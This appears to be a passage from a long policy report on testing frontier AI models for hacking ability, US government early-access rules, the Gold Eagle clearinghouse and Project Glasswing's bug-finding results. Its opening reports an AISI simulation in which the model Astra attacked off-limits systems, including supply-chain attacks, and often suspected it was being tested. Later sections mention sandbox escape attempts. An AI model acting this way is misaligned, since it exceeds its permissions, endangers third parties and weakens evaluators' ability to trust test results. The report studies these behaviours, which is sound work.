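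AISI also based a new test on the incident. To test Astra, it simulated a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generated all the responses from the simulated internet, so Astra could not reach anything real. Astra took malicious actions like those in July in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it.

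OpenAI's own tests had been more reassuring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two results are compatible because the tests put the model in different situations, but they show why it is useful to have a tester who didn't design the developer's own tests. AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might behave better if it believed the victims were real.

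### How long testers get, and what changes

The value of a test depends on how long the testers have, which version of the model they see, and whether the developer acts on what they find. Published accounts give incomplete information on all three. The table below draws on the NIST, AISI and OpenAI accounts already mentioned. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, are private organisations.

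| Model and tester | Days of testing | Version tested | Change reported with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 40-plus evaluations | Not given | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | "Voluntary product improvements", without examples |
| Mythos Preview, AISI's first tests | Not given | A version from before deployment | None |
| Mythos Preview, AISI's later tests | Not given | A newer checkpoint | None |
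| GPT-6 Astra, AISI | Not given | Not given | None; follow-up experiments still under way |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research | Three | Near-final | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio | Not given | Pre-release versions with and without safeguards | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, four private firms attacking its safeguards | Not given | Model with safeguards, plus feedback on what blocked each attempt | None; they found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria |

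Apollo had three days to test Astra, but only two with fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. At one of the higher reasoning settings, 41% of Astra's samples mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that a low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence that the model was safe, given how often it showed awareness of testing and how little time Apollo had. A short test can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, since one successful attack is enough, but it is much less reliable for showing that a model lacks one.

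The version tested matters because a model can improve after testing ends. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic gave the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview to its partners as well. Anyone relying on AISI's first results would have underestimated the capabilities of the model those partners had. AISI noted that capabilities can jump without a new model release.

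Clear examples of a government test changing a release are hard to find. The best evidence of any effect is that Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened their filters after the institutes found ways through them. However, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that although companies have greatly improved their safeguards, every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

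OpenAI's release of Astra shows how the decision works in practice. *Path to Astra* attributed the model's delay to OpenAI's own assessment and an earlier security incident, and did not mention a government institute. When OpenAI released the model, it published AISI's unwelcome findings in the system card and said that AISI was still running experiments to interpret them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the results, but it did not wait for the experiments to finish, and the agreement gave AISI no way to make it wait.

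### Measuring a model and defending with it

When Mythos Preview takes over the network in The Last Ones, it exploits vulnerabilities that AISI's experts put there. These don't need patching because no business uses the network. The test shows that a model can carry out this kind of attack, but it doesn't fix similar weaknesses in real networks, such as a hospital's.

An institute can also use a model defensively, to look for faults in a real system. AISI did this in July 2026, when its engineers used frontier models to search its own research platform for faulty settings. An institute with early access could do the same for a ministry or a water company, but it would need permission, people who know the system, and someone to make the repairs. It would also need staff and computing time, probably taken from testing.

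Some evaluations fall in between because they use real software. Irregular had Astra attack real programs and devices. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which Irregular is reporting through responsible disclosure. OpenAI's experts also reported flaws that Astra had found in a browser and an operating system. Such tests can lead to patches, but they find flaws only in the software the testers chose, so they are a poor substitute for a programme that starts with the software most people depend on.

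Warnings are still useful because they can reach every organisation in the country, whereas early-access programmes reach far fewer. Ordinary precautions often address the weaknesses in AISI's ranges, and after testing Mythos Preview, AISI urged organisations to install updates regularly, limit who can access what, and keep proper logs. A hospital with two IT staff can do some of that without access to the model. It also has reason to act quickly, because AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

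Governments also need an assessment of a model's capabilities from someone other than the seller. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. AISI's results partly supported both Anthropic and the sceptics. They confirmed that Mythos Preview was a large step up from earlier models, but within weeks a publicly released model completed the same simulated attack equally often in AISI's tests. A minister who had heard only from Anthropic might have assumed that restricting Mythos Preview alone would contain the danger.

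A warning helps only if someone has the time and money to act on it. Basic precautions won't remove a flaw that nobody has found yet. A hospital can install updates promptly only after a software maintainer has produced them, and to produce them the maintainer needs to use a strong model or hear from someone who has.

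## How does the US system of 30-day government access work?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which addresses which defenders get a model and when, two questions the testing institutes' agreements leave open. A developer can now give the federal government a powerful model before any outside defender has it, then choose the first outside users together with officials. The order gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign computer networks and protects American military and classified ones.

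### What the order provides

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to build the system. They had to design classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House) and others. A model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored.

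The same bodies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider misuse. It can also work with the government to select the trusted partners who get the model early. This gives officials a new say in which defenders get access first, since Anthropic picked Glasswing's first partners itself. The order does not specify who decides if the company and the government disagree about a partner.

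The order rules out using this system to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. That clause does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and how voluntary the system is in practice depends partly on those powers.

The order also gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance, partly to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear how agencies will pay for this help.

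### Who gets the model, and when

The government's 30 days of access come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service explains. Many reports wrongly describe the 30 days as a period before public release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) makes this mistake, and Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) wrongly says that the government and its trusted partners share the 30 days before public release. The mistake is easy to make because the two dates are the same if a company releases a model to everyone at once.

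Suppose a company plans to give a model to its partners on 31 March and to the public on 1 June. The government could have it from 1 March, 30 days before the partners and three months before the public. A common misreading counts the 30 days back from the public release, which would make the government wait until 2 May, a month after the partners.

| Who has the model | From when, in this example | What the order specifies |
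|---|---|---|
| The company's staff | During development | Nothing |
| The federal government | 1 March | Up to 30 days before the partners |
| Trusted partners | 31 March | Company and government select them together; no minimum time before public release |
| The public | 1 June | Nothing; the company need not release the model at all |

The government's early access need not delay defenders, because it could take place in the last weeks before a release, while developers are testing the model and improving its safeguards. An earlier draft of the order proposed a 90-day period, but Trump called off the signing hours before the May ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the cut to 30 days let companies comply "without delaying new model releases", according to Breaking Defense.

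That is more plausible for an unfinished model than for one that is ready to use. If the government wants the finished version, partners could wait a month for a model they could already be using. Anthropic released a model of Mythos Preview's class to the public 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. If the government had first had 30 days of access and the public release date had stayed the same, a partner that started on the day of the announcement would have had 33 days of early access instead of 63. With a 90-day government turn, it would have had none.

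Anthropic could have postponed the public release by a month too, which would have preserved the partners' 63 days. But the partners would still have had a month less to prepare for attackers who were waiting for an open-weight model or another company's product, since neither depends on Anthropic's timetable.

How much harm the delay does also depends on what the government does with the model. It could scan widely used software for flaws and report them to the companies that maintain it. A browser maker that received such a report in the second week would be harmed much less than one that heard nothing for a month. The order doesn't require the government to share findings within the 30 days.

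### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the framework by its August deadline but kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials went through it with a group of companies the next day, and some of its contents leaked.

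According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the model files. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion. Officials from several agencies would take part in the government's review. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it.

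Axios also reports that "employees" would have limited access during the review, but doesn't specify whose employees. They are probably government employees, since the order asks for protection against insiders. If the limits applied to the developer's own staff, they would temporarily narrow the gap in access between the company and everyone else.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This should make the tests more accurate, but it also makes government testing more likely to delay partners' access.

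The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to justify. The framework reportedly says that it does not restrict open models after release. That is realistic, since nobody can recall the files, but the inability to recall them is also a strong reason to test the models before release. Politics may explain the exclusion. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, promoted American open-source AI at a security conference on the same day that the White House told developers about the exclusion. However, testing American open models would give no early warning of foreign ones, whose developers are unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

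It is also unclear who can become a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that even the eligibility of allied governments was uncertain. A British hospital may depend on the same software as an American one, but the British government doesn't know whether it can ask to become a partner.

Attempts to get the framework published have had little success. Officials told companies in August that they would hold a public event about it that month, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still had not released it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework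 has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later refused to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

### Should the threshold be secret?

The order doesn't require the framework to be secret, but it does require the benchmark to be classified. There are good reasons to classify it. The NSA's tests might use unpatched flaws or reveal how the agency breaks into foreign systems. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Foreign spies could also use a list of covered models to decide what to steal.

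These reasons apply much less to the framework, which covers procedures such as who may use a model and for how long. Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether the White House decided not to publish it for national security reasons, to avoid outside input, or for some other reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

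Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, objects to the secret threshold. He points out in Breaking Defense that a company can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the label "covered frontier model", or see or contest the test used to assign it. The label carries no duties under the order, so the immediate harm is small. The secrecy could become a serious problem if Congress or an agency later based restrictions on the label, because a company would face penalties under a test it couldn't check.

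Critics of the secret framework disagree about what the government is likely to do wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, argues that a rulebook can restrain companies only if outsiders know what is in it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute says the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are relevant or any good. By contrast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Fortune (2026) that he expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Publishing the procedures would help with all these concerns, since outsiders could see whether officials were too soft or too strict.

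Secrecy may also help the largest companies, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noting that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies that weren't briefed may stay out of the system because they know too little about it. The damage is probably limited while only a few companies have models strong enough to qualify. But a smaller company about to train its first such model can't plan for a review whose terms it hasn't seen.

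The government could publish the procedures and keep the test tasks classified, but there are signs that it is moving towards more secrecy. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cites reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, defenders without early access lose a source of warnings about what attackers may soon be able to do. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about CAISI's independence.

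### The NSA as a user

The NSA helps decide which models the government should see early, and it also wants to use them. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). "Access" could mean using a company's service, running a model on the government's own computers, or using one to test classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, and his remarks did not show that the 30-day system was fully operating.

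NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued three days after the order, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Defense One reports that the memorandum also encourages them to use several suppliers, so that they don't depend on one company. The NSA already ran into this problem when parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

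The NSA has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to examine how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to Defense One, which cites the New York Times. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* describes a search for flaws in Microsoft's products, which many of the same foreign targets presumably also use. Microsoft can protect its customers everywhere if the NSA reports a flaw, but they stay exposed to anyone else who finds it if the agency keeps it for spying. eWeek's account leaves open whether the government had used Mythos for attacks.

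The best-known exercise tested Mythos on the government's own classified systems. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and US Cyber Command. Later that month, KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reported a more limited account from an anonymous US official. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests through Project Glasswing. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

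The official's version is much less alarming than Warner's. It doesn't completely contradict him, because the official did not rule out that Mythos exploited the flaws later, or say how many systems had them. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. Without knowing whether the model had source code, passwords or a starting point inside the networks, it is hard to say what a foreign attacker with Mythos could have done.

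Even by the official's account, the exercise is a good argument for giving the government early access, because no browser maker or security firm could decide on its own to scan a classified network, however good its model. This supports putting the NSA among the first users, but not necessarily making other defenders wait until the NSA has finished. Glasswing's other members were using Mythos Preview in the same period.

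### Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, so that flaws found with these models reach people who can fix them. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Its job is to collect findings from government and industry, check them, decide which are most urgent and help get patches to users.

A bank's security team, a hospital chain and a freelance researcher might all use AI to scan the booking program that thousands of clinics use, and find the same missing length check. The program's maintainers would then get three reports and have to read and test each one. If the finders sent their reports to Gold Eagle instead, it could recognise the duplicates, confirm the flaw and send the maintainers one report with a priority attached. It could also tell other participants that someone had already scanned the program, so they could scan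 different software.

Some of the material comes from the government's own scans. A White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Mythos, to find flaws (CyberScoop, *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). Outside reports enter through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed with the government. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps validate flaws (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

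The Treasury manages the programme with help from CISA and the Defense Department. At the launch, the administration had not named an agency to run daily operations or explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

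Gold Eagle mainly produces information, such as ranked lists of flaws and advice on fixing them. It doesn't order companies to fix anything. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but a private clinic can ignore a warning. Volunteer maintainers still have to write the patch, even if they receive one clear report instead of three.

The White House (2026) promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said Gold Eagle had already begun taking them in. It did not say how many flaws had been received or fixed, so the announcement is not evidence of results. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

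GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* points out that Gold Eagle also needs companies to trust it with their findings. A central collection of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service that stole it. Companies may also worry about the NSA, which has its own uses for unpatched flaws and was given a consulting role in setting up the clearinghouse by the order. A software maker with many foreign customers could reasonably want a guarantee that the government will use its reports only to fix flaws.

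## What have defenders found and fixed with early access?

Most of the public evidence about what early access has achieved comes from Project Glasswing. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels, in their software. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

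Cloudflare, which protects millions of websites and applications, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6, a model anyone could buy. Other partners reported faster repairs. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

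The partners counted the 10,000 flaws they found, and Anthropic published the total without saying how many the partners had fixed. Outsiders can't check the total because Anthropic is withholding most details until users have installed the patches. The figure for Cloudflare also comes from Anthropic. Cloudflare's own account, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), describes scanning more than 50 of its code repositories but gives no bug count.

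### How Mozilla fixed 271 bugs

Mozilla's results are easier to assess because it published a breakdown by severity and a sample of the bug reports. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 180 of the 271 bugs were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla built a system that gives the model one part of the browser's code at a time, tells it that the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case, which is a small page or program that triggers the bug. The system runs the test case and drops any suspected bug it can't reproduce. It then removes duplicates, and engineers rate the remaining bugs and write, test and ship patches. More than 100 people contributed code to this effort.

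One of the bugs was in how Firefox lays out tables. The browser stored a row count in a field that could hold values only up to 65,535, and it normally capped larger values. But a web page can tell a table cell to extend to the end of the table, however long that is. A page that did this and then added more than 65,535 rows bypassed the cap and overflowed the field. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to make it crash, had missed the bug for years.

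Mozilla rates bugs by the kind of crash they cause and assumes that a skilled attacker could exploit them. It seldom builds the exploit, so that it can spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. A "high" rating therefore doesn't mean Mozilla has shown that an attacker could take over someone's computer. An attacker would usually need to combine several bugs, because Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a compartment with few privileges. In Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried one way out of the sandbox and failed, because engineers had redesigned that part of the browser after human researchers had used it to escape.

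Mozilla attributes the tenfold increase over Firefox 148 to both better models and its own improved methods, so the increase does not measure the difference between two models alone. Mozilla built its system after Anthropic sent it a first batch of bugs in February, refined it with Opus 4.6, and could then replace that model with Mythos Preview with little extra work.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Outsiders reported 41 of April's bugs, and Mythos Preview found the 271 fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla found the other 111 in roughly equal shares with Mythos Preview (for other releases), other AI models, and older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found around 310 of the 423, and other models around 40. Some of that difference may reflect how long Mozilla ran each model.

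### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Anthropic's figures show how many of those remained after each later stage.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
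| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

Checking is slow because a person has to reproduce each flaw and judge how bad it is. Six outside security firms did most of this work. They or Anthropic then had to check that nobody had already fixed the flaw and write the maintainers a detailed report. About 91% of the checked flaws were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model's rating. Anthropic calculated that if the same share of the unchecked flaws proved to be real and serious, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The true number could be lower if the firms began with the most convincing candidates.

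Anthropic could have reported flaws faster. It had sent maintainers 530 serious ones and had another 827, all confirmed, waiting. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, and many were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Other maintainers wanted everything at once, so Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked reports. The 530 include 175 of these that the model had rated serious.

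Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since most maintainers were still early in their 90 days. It also thought it had missed some fixes that maintainers shipped without an announcement. It acknowledged that its reports were adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers.

By June, many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches, according to Anthropic. Someone still has to check that a patch doesn't damage the rest of the program. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on. Cloudflare knew of security teams that aimed to install patches within two hours of a flaw's publication. It warned that a company whose tests take a day can meet that target only by skipping them, and might then ship something worse than the original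 bug.

Work remains after maintainers release a patch. One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so that a fake bank site looked genuine. The wolfSSL developers have patched it, but device makers still have to put the new version into their products. SRLabs, a security consultancy, argues that the number of flaws found is not an outcome, because risk falls only when maintainers accept a report, fix the flaw and release the fix, and everyone who builds on their code adopts it.

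### Progress since May

Anthropic's dashboard tracks the same process for flaws of every severity. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic and include findings by other Claude models.

| Flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
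| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the reports in May and only 71% in November. The fall may partly reflect how recent some of the later reports were, but it is also consistent with maintainers struggling to keep up.

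Anthropic's own capacity also remained a problem. Its reviewers had confirmed thousands of findings that it had not yet passed on. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says many were real bugs that it and the firms had lacked the capacity to report.

On 8 October Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source maintainers can ask it to run on their projects, provided they check the results themselves. By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers get findings sooner this way, but they also have to do the checking that the six firms used to do. Anthropic says part of its $35 million in open-source credits is for organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects or automate the patching.

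### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (9 November 2026) is the harshest public assessment. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Its researcher Patrick Garrity has followed Glasswing since April and worked mainly from Anthropic's ledger, which lists each finding with a hash and a status.

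Garrity found that Anthropic had marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, and called the result "a staggering failure". Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. It had marked about 1,650 entries as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, yet the share of findings it described as genuine had risen to 94.2%.

The figure of 217 fixes is too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the dispute, points out that it counts only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws on the same date. The dashboard had shown 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so maintainers had patched about 200 more in two months, rather than the 15 suggested by the ledger. Garrity noticed the mismatch at the time and suspected that nobody was reviewing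 the ledger properly. His criticism is fair, since a company that publishes a ledger so that others can check its claims should keep it consistent with its dashboard.

It is fairer to compare the number of fixes with the 5,087 reported flaws. Dividing it by all 37,966 candidates is misleading because most of them have never been reported to a maintainer. Even so, fixing 12% of reported flaws is still a poor result for a project that is seven months old.

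Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's findings. Garrity misunderstood the term and took duplicates as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Anthropic found many duplicates among the flaws it had already reported, so some maintainers probably spent time on the same bug twice. Garrity's September analysis has better evidence that Anthropic was sometimes too slow. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

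He is right to distrust the 94.2%, though Anthropic didn't miscalculate it. The figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total. It also counts bugs as genuine even if someone had already reported them or the maintainers don't intend to fix them. It therefore measures how many of the checked findings were real, not how many were new or important. Claude also often overrated how serious its findings were. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude had called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

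### The case of curl

Garrity's other main example is curl, a program for transferring data that has run on 110 operating systems. In May, curl's lead developer described the results of a first scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). Mythos Preview had reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of work, the curl team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms.

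On 6 November Stenberg said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault. VulnCheck gives the status of 34 of them. Curl had found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet decided on nine.

About a quarter of the 25 reports that curl had judged described a security flaw, and none of those flaws was serious. Some of the rejected reports may have described ordinary bugs worth fixing, as one of the first five did. But Anthropic had sent them as security reports, so the curl team had to examine each one. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only if they are made publicly, because it now receives so many reports from all sources.

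Curl isn't typical, because few programs have had as many security reviews. A project that has never had one would probably get more serious findings. The team had also run several other AI scanners before Mythos Preview, and Stenberg saw no evidence that the problems it found were more advanced than the ones they had found.

SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the first Mythos scan found 18 more flaws in Curl, all of which the scan had missed. Four were of medium severity and 14 of low, and one was 25 years old.

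### What the dispute leaves out

Anthropic's ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product and patches it quietly, the ledger won't include the fix. Cornelißen makes this point in Anthropic's defence, and it is a good reason not to judge the whole of Glasswing by 217 fixes or by 629. But accepting it means giving credit for repairs that readers can't see. Mozilla, unusually, has published enough for outsiders to judge.

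VulnCheck benefits if customers believe that most reported flaws don't matter and that they need help picking out the few that do. Its figures come mostly from Anthropic, so this interest affects its interpretation more than its data. Cornelißen also has a commercial interest, since he runs a small AI bug-finding service. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes this to checking every finding and including proof in each report. The comparison with Anthropic's programme is rough, since 120 reports put far less strain on maintainers than 5,087. But it suggests that the programme's low share of fixes has more to do with the volume of reports and how well they were checked than with the model.

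### Could public models have found the same flaws?

Defenders were already using AI to find flaws before Glasswing. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. Anthropic released that model to the public the same day, so judging early access requires knowing what Mythos Preview added beyond publicly available models.

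The most careful attempt to measure AI models' cyber skills is Epoch AI's June 2026 review, which treats finding a flaw and exploiting it separately. For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 tests into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which the public could use, was two or three months ahead.

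According to Epoch, some people saw no difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview because they used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview in the comparison, or relied on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations in the CVE system, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The count exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and by 262% in May. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview was responsible, but Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI's programme added more. Companies might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on running Opus 4.6. Epoch knew of no bug-finding test hard enough to settle the question.

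Several smaller comparisons suggest that older or cheaper models could have found at least some of these flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in an entire program.

Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) describes a test by Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant who thinks the warnings about Mythos are marketing. He ran two of Anthropic's cheaper public models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, in a system he had built. In two minutes and for 75 cents, they found eight vulnerabilities, including two that Mythos Preview had also found. The test shows that almost anyone could have found some of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview did, but two matches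 are too few to estimate how many.

Cloudflare's comparison is more informative because it ran the models on the same code with the same tools. Other frontier models found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but they described an interesting bug well and then stopped without establishing whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview wrote code to trigger the bug, ran it, and revised its theory if nothing happened. It could also combine several minor bugs, which a company might have left unfixed for years, into one serious attack.

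Those abilities matter for defence because checking reports is one of the slowest stages. A report with a working demonstration is much quicker to confirm than one that only describes a possible problem. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter most. The maintainers' much lower severity ratings show that this judgement was still poor, even if it was better than earlier models'.

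Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (authorised mock attacks) in under three weeks. It was using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the results it reported don't help to distinguish between the companies' models.

### Why a public model led to more patches

The clearest sign that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty comes from Opus 4.7, a model available without early access. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security in public beta, business customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, Anthropic's scan with the stronger Mythos Preview had led to 97 known patches in open-source software.

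The businesses were faster mainly because they were fixing their own code. Their engineers could review, approve and install a suggested patch without privately reporting the flaw to outside maintainers or waiting for a volunteer to find time. Mozilla had the same advantage, as well as a large team that could put other work aside.

The two numbers can't be compared directly as measures of safety, because Anthropic gave no severity ratings for the 2,100, and a flaw in one company's internal software usually endangers far fewer people than a flaw in wolfSSL. But they suggest that early access is most useful to organisations that control the code they scan and have people to fix it. For an open-source project with two volunteers, a stronger model could just mean a longer list of unfixed bugs. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*,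 reports that the model Anthropic released in November is better still at finding bugs.

### Has early access prevented attacks?

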